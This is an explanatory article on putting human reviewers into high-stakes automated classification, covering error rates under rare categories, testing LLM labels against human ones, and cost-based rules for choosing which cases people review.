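# Human review and hybrid annotation in high-stakes automated classification

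## What automated classification is and where people enter it

In automated classification, a computer system called a classifier sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. It takes in a mammogram, a benefit claim, a legal document or an online post and returns a label, such as "suspicious" or "clear". Some classifiers are statistical models that engineers fitted to thousands of past cases with known answers. Others are large language models (LLMs), general text models that a user instructs in ordinary words. Both kinds can process far more cases than a staff of readers could, but they make mistakes. Organisations that use classifiers for serious purposes therefore usually involve people at some stage of the process, and the stage determines which mistakes those people can catch.

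### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each case a score for how likely it is to belong to a category. Somebody then chooses a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. For example, ADNEX estimates before surgery how likely it is that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, a woman whose score is 10% or more is a candidate for the more extensive operation. ADNEX flagged 578 women at that threshold. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour, and the other 164 were false positives, cases the model wrongly put in the category. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour. These were false negatives, cases the model wrongly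 left out.

Nearly every evaluation reports measures calculated from these four counts. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves alone, 296 of 460, or 64%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs precision, because nobody yet knows whether that patient is one of the 434 positives or the 460 negatives. All three measures also depend on a reference label, which testers treat as correct. In medicine, later events often supply this label, but for online posts it usually comes from people who have read the same posts, and they do not always agree.

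The 10% threshold depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of a needless operation. Suppose a missed cancer does harm L, a needless operation does harm F, and the probability of cancer is p. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from operating and p × L from not operating, so operating is better when p/(1 − p) is greater than F/L. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation, the threshold is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, a disagreement about values that testing cannot settle. Clinicians at the low end would accept up to 19 needless operations for each cancer treated, and those at the high end would accept up to three for every two.

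The reasoning also assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of cases with a score of 0.9 belong to the category. The 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX's scores implied, so its scores were too low overall. When scores are too low, a score of 10% corresponds to a real risk somewhat higher than 10%, and surgeons who use 10% as their threshold accept more missed cancers than they meant to.

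### What happens when the category is rare

About half of the women in the ADNEX data had a malignant tumour, but much large-scale sorting is used to find something far rarer. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% might sort 100,000 cases, of which only 0.5% truly belong to the category (the prevalence).

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
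| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The classifier finds 450 of the 500 positives and raises 4,975 false alarms, so only 8.3% of its flags are right. It has not malfunctioned. Five per cent of a very large group is simply a bigger number than 90% of a very small one, as the general formula makes plain:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

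Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a misleading measure here. The classifier's accuracy is about 95%, but a rule that labels every case negative would score 99.5% and find nothing. The rarer the category, as Van Calster and colleagues note, the more easily this rule beats a real model on accuracy. Whether the classifier is worth using depends again on the harms. Compared with the all-negative rule, it avoids 450 misses but adds 4,975 false alarms, so if people act on every flag, a miss has to be more than eleven times as bad as a false alarm to justify using it. The plainest argument for adding people is that the classifier becomes much more worthwhile if a reviewer (a person who labels a case or checks the machine's label, with the power to change it) can remove most of the false alarms with little effort before anyone acts on them.

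Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, depends on how common the condition is in the population tested. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but if 5% has it, only 19% are. Precision measured in a specialist clinic is therefore a poor guide to precision in mass screening. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between settings, although *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that the make-up of the study population can change them too.

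Single summary scores also do not show whether errors are mostly false positives or missed cases. *Beyond accuracy* compares two diagnostic tests with the same Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.75. At a prevalence of 20%, most of one test's errors are false positives, while the other test makes fewer errors, divided about evenly between the two types. At 30%, the second test produces more missed cases than false positives, although the test itself has not changed. Anyone deciding what reviewers should look at needs to know which of these patterns applies.

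### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a classifier's errors are severe, hard to reverse, unequally harmful, or borne by people who cannot easily object. One of these can be enough, though they tend to occur together. A person who loses a disability benefit to a false fraud flag may miss the rent and lose their flat, may not get it back when the payments resume, and may never learn that a classifier was involved.

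Governments have drawn up similar lists. In the EU, the AI Act's *Article 7*, which takes effect for most listed uses in December 2027, sets out what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a new use to the law's high-risk list. The criteria include how severe the harm is, whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, any imbalance of power between them and the organisation using the system, and how easily the result can be corrected. Under the law, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. So an office cannot argue that such a harm was minor because it paid the arrears later.

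The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and place a system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The level depends partly on how long the decision lasts and how reversible it is. The government requires more human involvement at higher levels.

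The US federal government treats a use of AI as high-impact when the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for instance, someone's rights, health or access to a job. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, applies this test to recruitment. A use generally falls outside the high-impact class if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and justifies the decision from them, but a human signature at the end is not enough by itself. The principle is sensible but hard to enforce. A file can show that an official opened the documents, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the official would have reached the same result without the machine's summary.

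### Where people stand

In the common terms set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In practice, people use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human-in-the-loop" can mean both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a clearer test, based on whether the output would occur if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would but the person can still stop or change it. A machine that acts only once someone approves has a gate, while one that acts unless someone vetoes within a minute has a switch. The two may look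 almost identical on a screen, but when the reviewer is busy or asleep, only the machine with the switch acts.

People can enter automated classification at six points, and the 100,000 cases above show roughly what each involves.

People can read and label all 100,000 cases themselves. Organisations often make reference labels this way, though usually on a much smaller set. People can also confirm every machine label, which still means reviewing 100,000 cases, though each may take only a glance. Because a reviewer must approve every label, they could in principle catch errors of both kinds. But the reviewer sees the machine's answer first and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

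Selective review takes less reviewer time than reviewing every case, because people check only some cases and the machine's label stands for the rest. Reviewers might check every flagged case, or every case in a review band, a range of scores where the machine's label is least certain. If they check only the flagged cases, they have 5,425 to read and can clear up to 4,975 false alarms, but they will not see the 50 positives the machine missed.

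Independent reading does reach those 50. A person labels the case without seeing the machine's label, and a rule settles any disagreement, often through adjudication by another person or a meeting. Reading every case this way brings the workload back to 100,000, but it gives the organisation a second judgement that does not depend on the first. Baum and Laux rightly treat this independence as a separate question from gates and switches, because two people may have the same power over a decision while one has formed their own view of the case and the other has absorbed the machine's.

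An audit sample is a random selection of cases that people label to measure the machine's errors. An organisation can use the results to decide whether to move the threshold or retrain the model. According to Baum and Laux, a periodic audit of this kind changes only future decisions, unless the organisation holds its decisions back until the audit is done.

Finally, people can hear appeals, reopening a case after someone objects. Appeals help only those who know about the decision and have the means to fight it. They are also unlikely to catch errors that look like good news. A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud has good reason to complain, but a woman whose tumour the classifier missed will not appeal because she has been told that nothing was found.

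Most real systems involve people at several of these points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital whose software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist reviews the software's flags and makes the diagnosis, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in a model's performance. Each of them sees something the others cannot. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that simply adding a person to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes. Whether it does depends on where the person enters the process and the conditions they work under, both of which can be tested.

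### Single decisions, datasets and totals

So far each label has mattered because somebody acts on it, but plenty of classification is done for other reasons. A researcher may want a labelled dataset to analyse, or a platform may want to know what share of its traffic is abusive, and no individual's treatment depends on any one label. Hopkins and King (2010) noted in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that computer scientists had mostly built methods to classify single documents, while social scientists wanted the proportion of documents in each category. A method can classify single documents well and still give a biased estimate of those proportions.

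In the running example, someone who counts the flags will report 5,425 positives, a prevalence of 5.4%, when the true prevalence is 0.5%. An analyst who knows both error rates can work back from 5.4% to 0.5% without correcting any labels. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) observes that errors in a count can also cancel out. If a classifier misses 50 of 500 positives and raises 50 false alarms, it produces the correct total, which is enough for a statistician who needs only the count, but it still misclassifies 100 people.

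The errors may also stop cancelling out when the mix of cases changes. If the number of positives doubles to 1,000 and the error rates stay the same, that classifier misses 100 and still raises about 50 false alarms, so its count is now about 50 short. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which concerns methods for estimating such proportions, states that counting a classifier's labels works worse the more the new cases differ from those it learned from. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), labelling errors in research datasets can also bias later analysis, even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. If a classifier misses complaints more often when the writer uses a second language, a study based on its labels would find that second-language speakers complain less. A larger dataset would make this false finding look more certain without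 correcting it.

Single decisions and totals therefore need different safeguards. For a single decision, someone must be able to catch an error in that particular case, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. A total needs a properly drawn sample and a good estimate of the error rates, but nobody has to look at most of the cases. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, separates enforcement from measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. It draws a sample each day, has an LLM label it, and checks the LLM against human labels. Scores from its enforcement models help choose which posts enter the sample, but they are never used as labels, and a weighting step removes their influence on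 the estimate. Even so, a small labelling error rate can distort the estimate when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, if a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the measured violations are false.

Kupor's memorandum draws the same boundary in law-like terms: aggregate evaluation of a hiring programme is generally not high-impact, provided no individual employment decision depends on the output. This condition matters because labels remain available after they have served their original purpose. A welfare office that classifies 100,000 claims to estimate its total fraud will also have a list of 5,425 flagged claimants by name, 4,975 of whom did nothing wrong. If a manager later sends a letter to everyone on the list, the office has made 5,425 individual decisions, and the audit sample that was good enough for estimating the total protects none of the recipients.

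## When a classification task should not be left to a machine alone

Before an office acts on a list of flagged claimants, it needs to know how often the classifier is wrong on the office's own cases. A vendor's accuracy figure comes from other cases, so the office has to run its own test. The result determines how much of the work a machine can do alone.

### Testing against independent human labels

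The office first writes down its categories and the rules for applying them. It then draws a random sample from the cases the classifier will face. People label the sample under those rules without seeing the machine's labels, which would bias their own. Once they finish, the office compares the two sets of labels for each category and subgroup. If the designers change the classifier or its instructions because of the results, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

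The sample has to be random because checking only disputed cases misses the mistakes that both labelers made. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, had experts review the cases where the machine and non-expert staff disagreed. The experts could settle those disagreements, but any mistake that the machine and staff shared would have gone unnoticed because nobody reviewed the cases where they agreed.

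Overall agreement can also hide poor performance in one category. For *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two clinical students sorted 500 answers from medical language models into three kinds of failure. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases. The students agreed with the automated labels on 94% of one kind, 82% of another and 71% of the third. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person checked an LLM's labels for whether a text attributed a sensitive diagnosis to a patient. The two agreed on 85% of 300 texts, and the LLM missed no diagnosis, but 19 of its 51 positive labels were wrong.

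Each subgroup also needs its own error rate. A classifier with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong on 20% of cases from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and on about 3% of the remaining cases.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose people check 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. When n cases contain no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

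*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps lawyers sort and read the documents of a company that is up for sale. An expert checked 41 of the system's extracted answers and found them all correct. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the researchers call the sample too small for a robust estimate. They also tested how well the system sorts documents into 72 types, using one set of 76 documents and another of 73. Each set averaged about one document per type, so they could not give stable figures for individual types.

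The rule applies to each error rate separately. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of positives, a tester needs to run it on about 300 actual positives and find no misses. At the 0.5% prevalence of the earlier example, a random sample of 300 cases contains one or two positives on average, and more than a fifth of such samples contain none. Collecting 300 positives would take about 60,000 random cases, more than half the total workload. Measuring precision takes much less labeling, since a few hundred flagged cases are enough.

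People may be tempted to skip testing a classifier against hand-labelled cases because the labelling is laborious. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical researchers found hand-labelling a subset of patients a major bottleneck and preferred ad hoc checks that quickly showed them how to improve their instructions. These checks are useful for improving instructions, but they do not measure the error rate.

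### Twenty-seven tasks with GPT-4

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, ran this kind of test with GPT-4, then the strongest LLM available, on 27 tasks from 11 datasets used in recent social science articles. The original researchers had kept the data in password-protected archives or shared them on request, so the answers were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data, whereas answers to public benchmarks may be. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken gave GPT-4 the human coders' instructions or the closest description they could find. They compared its labels with the human ones on 250 texts, revised the instructions to address the errors, and tested the revised instructions on 1,000 new texts.

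The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. GPT-4's median F1 was 0.71, but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. Precision and recall both exceeded 0.7 on eight tasks. On nine others, at least one fell below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the positives, raised more false alarms than correct flags, or both. It scored 0.26 and 0.81 on two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches, so a good score on one category did not reliably predict a good score on another, even in the same texts.

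GPT-4 produced more false positives than false negatives on 20 of the 27 tasks. Its median recall was 0.83 and its median precision was 0.65, and Pangakis and Wolken suggested that people could review everything it had marked as positive. GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarising a text. It did worse when a label depended on the context of a conversation or on cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart. Revising the instructions brought only small gains.

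They also trained BERT, a smaller, older language model, on the human labels. GPT-4 outperformed BERT on 18 of 27 tasks when BERT had 250 training texts, but with 1,000 texts, BERT did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data. An organisation that labels many cases by hand anyway may therefore do better to train its own cheap classifier, provided it sets aside some labels for testing.

### Newer models on expert work

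GPT-4 is now several generations old, and some expert tasks that once looked out of reach for models have become routine. In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on free-text notes from a German stroke registry, using 89 possible labels. On 300 notes not used to tune the instructions, it reached an F1 of 96.5% against the consensus of two clinicians. Each clinician labelled the notes before seeing the model's labels, but both had seen them by the time they resolved their disagreements. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models grading medical answers matched an expert on 93% to 95% of 552 criteria. *AStockArena* (2026) reports that, on records of trading decisions, mean agreement with expert consensus was about 95% for GPT-6 Pro and 93% for GPT-6 Astra after some categories were merged.

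Results are much worse on other expert tasks. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, gave six LLMs the records of 288 emergency patients and asked whether doctors had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Two physicians reviewed each case and, after settling their disagreements, identified 39 positives. Among patients who went home and came back to be admitted within 72 hours, the models found between 43% and 86% of the positives. Among patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within a day, they found between 6% and 56%. These figures are rough because there were few positives. The best result, 18 of 21, has a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 95%.

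*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real legal citations and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4's performance varied between tasks, and the performance of newer models still does. The newer models seem most dependable when a writer has already stated the finding, as a clinician does in a stroke registry. They are less dependable when they have to judge whether a conclusion follows, or whether somebody should have reached it sooner.

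### Conditions that call for caution

Accuracy is misleading when positive cases are rare, even with recent models, so these tasks call for caution. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* compares GPT models with physicians on whether a cancer had spread to distant parts of the body. Both groups were right in 76% to 85% of cases, but the models' sensitivity was between 0% and 15%, while the lowest-scoring physician reached 33%.

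When some errors do more harm than others, agreement with human labels can mislead because it counts every error equally. Of the six models that Marks and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini agreed most with the physicians, almost as well as they agreed with each other. It found 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses and raised 31 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the physicians least, but it found 28 missed diagnoses and raised 103 false alarms. Most of the records contained no missed diagnosis, so a model that seldom raised an alarm agreed with the physicians most of the time. Switching from GPT-5 mini to Claude Sonnet 4 finds 18 more missed diagnoses but raises 72 more false alarms. At five minutes a record, reading the additional flagged records takes 25 minutes per additional diagnosis, slightly less than the 27 to 45 minutes per diagnosis it took to read every record.

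When a category is contested, there may be no settled answer against which to judge a machine's label. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert, a professional annotation team and five models labelled the same 90 items from an astronomy study. No labeller, human or machine, reliably matched the others, although the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to agree with each other. Agreement between machines is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

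Tasks that need expert knowledge are risky to automate when a wrong label looks plausible to non-experts. Verma found that models often accepted a wrong page because it dealt with the same topic as the claim. Even with extra time to reason, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of these errors in court opinions. Telling models to check the cited page helped them catch more errors but also led to more false alarms. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the missed errors may be pages that did support the claim.

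A sound test can become obsolete as the data change. In the emergency study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the missed diagnoses in one patient group and 22% in the other with identical instructions, which suggests how large the effect could be. If a hospital's mix of patients shifted from the first group towards the second, its screening would catch far fewer missed diagnoses even if the software stayed the same. Record-keeping also changes. Marks and colleagues used intensive-care cases only from 2024 onwards because the hospitals had coded earlier ones less reliably.

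An LLM's labels can change with the prompt or the model version, so a test result applies only to the exact set-up tested. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked LLMs which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Telling the LLM to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder changed the result by 85 percentage points. When six LLMs each compared the same pair 20 times, the share of answers favouring the first option ranged from 15% to 100% across the models. These differences probably overstate the risk for a well-defined category, since nobody knows which business would succeed and an activist may reasonably judge it differently. Most of the models were also from 2024 and 2025.

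Smaller effects appear in ordinary work with newer models. When Asperger and colleagues added a list of abbreviations and some clinical rules to the prompt, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 83% to 93%, but its precision fell from 95% to 92%. Upgrading the model can also make results worse, as when GPT-5.4, without extra reasoning time, caught 49% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions, compared with 56% for the older GPT-5.

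Camuffo and colleagues propose a protocol in which researchers ask the model the same question in at least three equivalent wordings, repeat each several times, preferably use two families of models, and combine the answers by a rule they chose beforehand. They also record the exact model version and keep a fixed set of cases to run again whenever the version changes. Rerunning these cases can reveal changes in the model, but only fresh human labels can reveal changes in the incoming cases.

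### Which exclusions still hold

The protocol includes a list of tasks for which researchers should avoid LLM labels, or use them only as advice under strict human oversight:

- assessments of individuals with legal, ethical or material consequences, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis
- culturally sensitive labels
- expert tasks that go beyond what the model could have learned in training
- categories whose validity is in dispute
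- tasks where errors cost more than automation saves.

The rule against leaving expert tasks to a machine alone is the most outdated, at least if people read it as covering whole professions. GPT-5.4's results on stroke notes are hard to reconcile with a general ban on medical text. But some models missed most of the positives in emergency records, which are also medical text, so it makes sense to test each task separately. The rule for culturally sensitive labels also needs retesting, because GPT-4's trouble with national, racial and religious identities is evidence about a model that has since been replaced.

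Better models do not affect the case for excluding consequential decisions in the same way, because that case rests on accountability. A rejected job applicant needs somebody who can explain the decision and change it, however accurate the classifier is. This is a reason for a person to make the decision, but not for people to label every document behind it. Disputed categories remain a problem for any model and for people. The exclusion based on cost is sound but almost self-evident, and nobody can apply it until a test has measured the error rates.

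### When the human labels are unreliable too

The obvious objection to all this is that people make mistakes as well, so a test against their labels may punish a machine for being right. The arithmetic supports the objection. In the emergency study, two physicians agreed on 82% of cases. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that each physician independently gets it wrong at a rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

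(1 − e)² + e² = 0.82, so e = 0.10

If errors were independent and each physician were wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect machine would agree with a single physician only 90% of the time. A machine that was wrong in 5% of cases would appear to be wrong in 14%. Real errors are not independent, because a confusing record misleads everybody, so the physicians' true error rate may be higher than 10%. Having physicians settle their disagreements, as Marks and colleagues did, gives a better reference label but cannot remove the mistakes they share.

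Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took the objection further. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following written rules, and gave the same rules to 13 LLMs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

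People and machines also tended to disagree about the same texts. In *ReviewMap* (2026), which used 470 comments from peer reviews, a panel of leading models matched the most common human label on 97% of the comments where five people had been unanimous, but on only 75% of the rest. The corresponding figures in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), for passages from privacy policies, were 81% where three experts had agreed and 58% where they had not. Testers should report results for the two groups separately, because a machine label that differs from the human one is probably an error when several people independently agree, but is little evidence of who is wrong when they disagree.

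Vague instructions can cause low agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one such task, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. They conclude that there is little reason, on quality alone, to prefer careful human coders to a capable LLM. That is a fair reading of their data, but they had no training or trial round, and a practised team would probably have reached higher agreement. High agreement also doesn't rule out mistakes that people and models share.

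In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) suggest another test. They replace one human labeller at a time with an LLM and check whether agreement within the group stays nearly the same. Their LLM passed on film ratings, but they could not show equivalence on the truthfulness of political statements. Passing shows that the LLM's labels agree with the group's about as well as a person's would, which is enough for matters of taste but not for tasks where a label can be false.

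A machine may well be the better labeller when the alternative is an untrained or inattentive person. Nakamura and colleagues' 165 online workers agreed with the researchers less than the LLMs did. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), LLMs matched a senior linguist's labels better than non-expert annotators did on some classes of evaluative language. Evidence that a machine beats experts is harder to get. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the LLM agreed with three specialists 95.7% of the time, while the specialists agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but the specialists checked only 25 records. A stronger test would compare both the machine and the experts with a reference that neither produced, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

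### Different rules for different categories

Because error rates differ so much between categories, an organisation can automate only part of a task. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared human and LLM scores for requests that programmers had sent to ChatGPT. The LLM matched people most consistently on how precisely a request described the job. It regularly scored technical context too low, and it was inconsistent on whether the request included a way to check the answer. They therefore recommend selective automation. In their setting, the LLM could score precision, while people reviewed its scores for context and judged the third quality themselves.

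What human reviewers should do depends partly on whether the model's errors are false alarms or missed cases. For one category in *ReviewMap*, the leading models found 46 of the 51 comments that belonged to it, but flagged 75 of the 470 comments overall. A person who read only those 75 could remove the 29 false alarms but would still miss five comments that belonged. That may be acceptable for research on peer review, but if each of the five were a threat of violence, people would need to read the unflagged comments as well.

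A policy that sends only certain categories to human review has to sort cases by the machine's label, because the true category is unknown. Suppose a benefits office lets a classifier handle letters it labels "routine" and sends those it labels "hardship" to staff. If the classifier labels a hardship letter "routine", no staff member will read it. Before automating the routine pile, the office needs to draw a random sample from it and count the hardship letters. If staff read 300 and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, or 1,000 hardship letters in every 100,000.

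## Choosing which cases go to a person

Sending whole categories to staff is a coarse way to divide the work, because most categories contain both easy and hard cases. A benefits office could instead use the machine's score for each letter, keeping its label when the score is clearly high or low and sending the rest to a reviewer. The office would then have to set the cutoffs and decide whether the score is the right basis for choosing which letters to review.

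### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the basic rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to label it. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. If the most likely label has a probability q of being right, the expected penalty for using it is 1 − q, so the system should reject the case whenever 1 − q is greater than c.

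For two categories, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule as two thresholds on p, the probability that a case is positive. The system gives a negative label below c and a positive one above 1 − c, and rejects everything in between. If c is 0.2, it rejects cases with p between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is more than 0.5, it never rejects a case, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

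Chow also related the error rate to the rejection rate. A case at the edge of the rejected group has a probability c of being wrong, so lowering c slightly, until the system rejects another 100 cases, avoids about 100 × c errors. That is 40 errors when c is 0.4 but only five when c is 0.05. The first rejections therefore avoid the most errors, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes when it restates the result. By the same reasoning, an operator can calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each value of c, without any reference labels, as long as the probabilities are right.

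### A review band from costs

Chow's simplest rule puts one price on every error, but a missed case and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose a false negative costs F, a false positive costs A and a review costs r, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. For a case with probability p of being positive, the office has three options:

- accept a negative label, at an expected cost of p × F
- accept a positive label, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × A
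- send the case to the reviewer, at a cost of r.

Accepting the negative label has a lower expected loss than review when p is below r/F, and so does accepting the positive label when p is above 1 − r/A. Cases with p between these two values go to a person.

If a review costs $5, a missed case $1,000 and a false alarm $50, the band runs from 0.005 to 0.90. A reviewer reads even a letter with a 1% chance of being positive, because accepting the machine's negative label has an expected cost of $10, which is more than the $5 review. Without a reviewer, the office would use a single threshold at A/(A + F), or 0.048. At that score, either label has an expected cost of $47.62, so a perfect review would be worth up to that much.

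All this depends on the scores being accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the exact knowledge Chow's rule needs is impossible to get in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the system needs to know only which side of a threshold a case falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

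The office therefore needs accurate scores at both 0.005 and 0.90. The $1,000 errors happen at the lower value, which is also much harder to check. If people label 1,000 letters that score about 0.005 and find five positives, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Labeling 1,000 letters that score about 0.90 would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

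Now suppose that the reviewer misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives. The cost of sending a case to review becomes

r + 0.10 × p × F + 0.05 × (1 − p) × A = 7.5 + 97.5p

in dollars. Accepting a negative label costs 1,000p, which is less than this when p is below 0.0083. Accepting a positive label costs 50(1 − p), which is less when p is above 0.288. The band has shrunk from 0.005–0.90 to about 0.008–0.29.

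The top of the band falls so far because the reviewer can now make expensive mistakes there. Among 1,000 letters that score 0.5, 500 are positive. If the office accepts a positive label for all 1,000, the 500 false alarms cost $25,000. A reviewer would clear 475 of them, saving $23,750, but would also clear 50 real cases, at a cost of $50,000, and would charge $5,000. A mistaken clearance costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, so reviewing high-scoring cases saves money only if the reviewer almost never clears a real one.

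The change is smaller at the bottom of the band. Nearly every letter there is negative, so the reviewer's false flags add about $2.50 to the $5 fee. The reviewer also finds only nine of every ten positives.

The band would vanish only if the reviewer's two error rates added up to about 90%. Even a mediocre reviewer is worth paying to read letters that score near 0.048, where the machine's own label is most costly. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer does equally well at every score. People often struggle with the same cases as machines, so an office should measure its reviewers' error rates on letters inside the band. The calculation also covers only money, and an office may have other reasons to put a person in charge of every adverse decision, whatever the score.

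### Working within a fixed budget

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and cannot add a review whenever one would be worthwhile. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from that limit. The operator chooses how many reviews to allow, tries many pairs of lower and upper thresholds, and discards the pairs that would send too many cases to people. The operator then picks the remaining pair with the best expected performance. Repeating the search with other review limits gives a curve of the best expected performance at each limit.

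The best position for the band depends on the goal. For accuracy it is around 0.5, because a perfect review of a case that scores p prevents an average of p or 1 − p errors, whichever is smaller. For F1 it is lower, and unequal costs can move it much further. In the benefits office, a perfect review saves $25 before the fee for a letter that scores 0.5 and $47.50 for one that scores 0.05. If staff have time for only one of the two, they should read the one that scores 0.05, even though it is almost certainly negative.

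Muric and Minton's formal objective counts only true positives, so an operator could maximise it by labelling every case positive. Their simulations are a better guide because they use F1 to compare pairs of thresholds. The researchers drew 10,000 scores from a distribution with one peak near 0 and one near 1, and ran each of 900 threshold pairs 100 times. With 20% of cases under review, the best F1 was about 0.93. The same distribution gives an F1 of about 0.88 with no review, so reviewing a fifth of the cases closed less than half of the gap to a perfect score. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall rose more slowly. When most scores lay near 0, as they do when a category is rare, reaching a given F1 took considerably more review.

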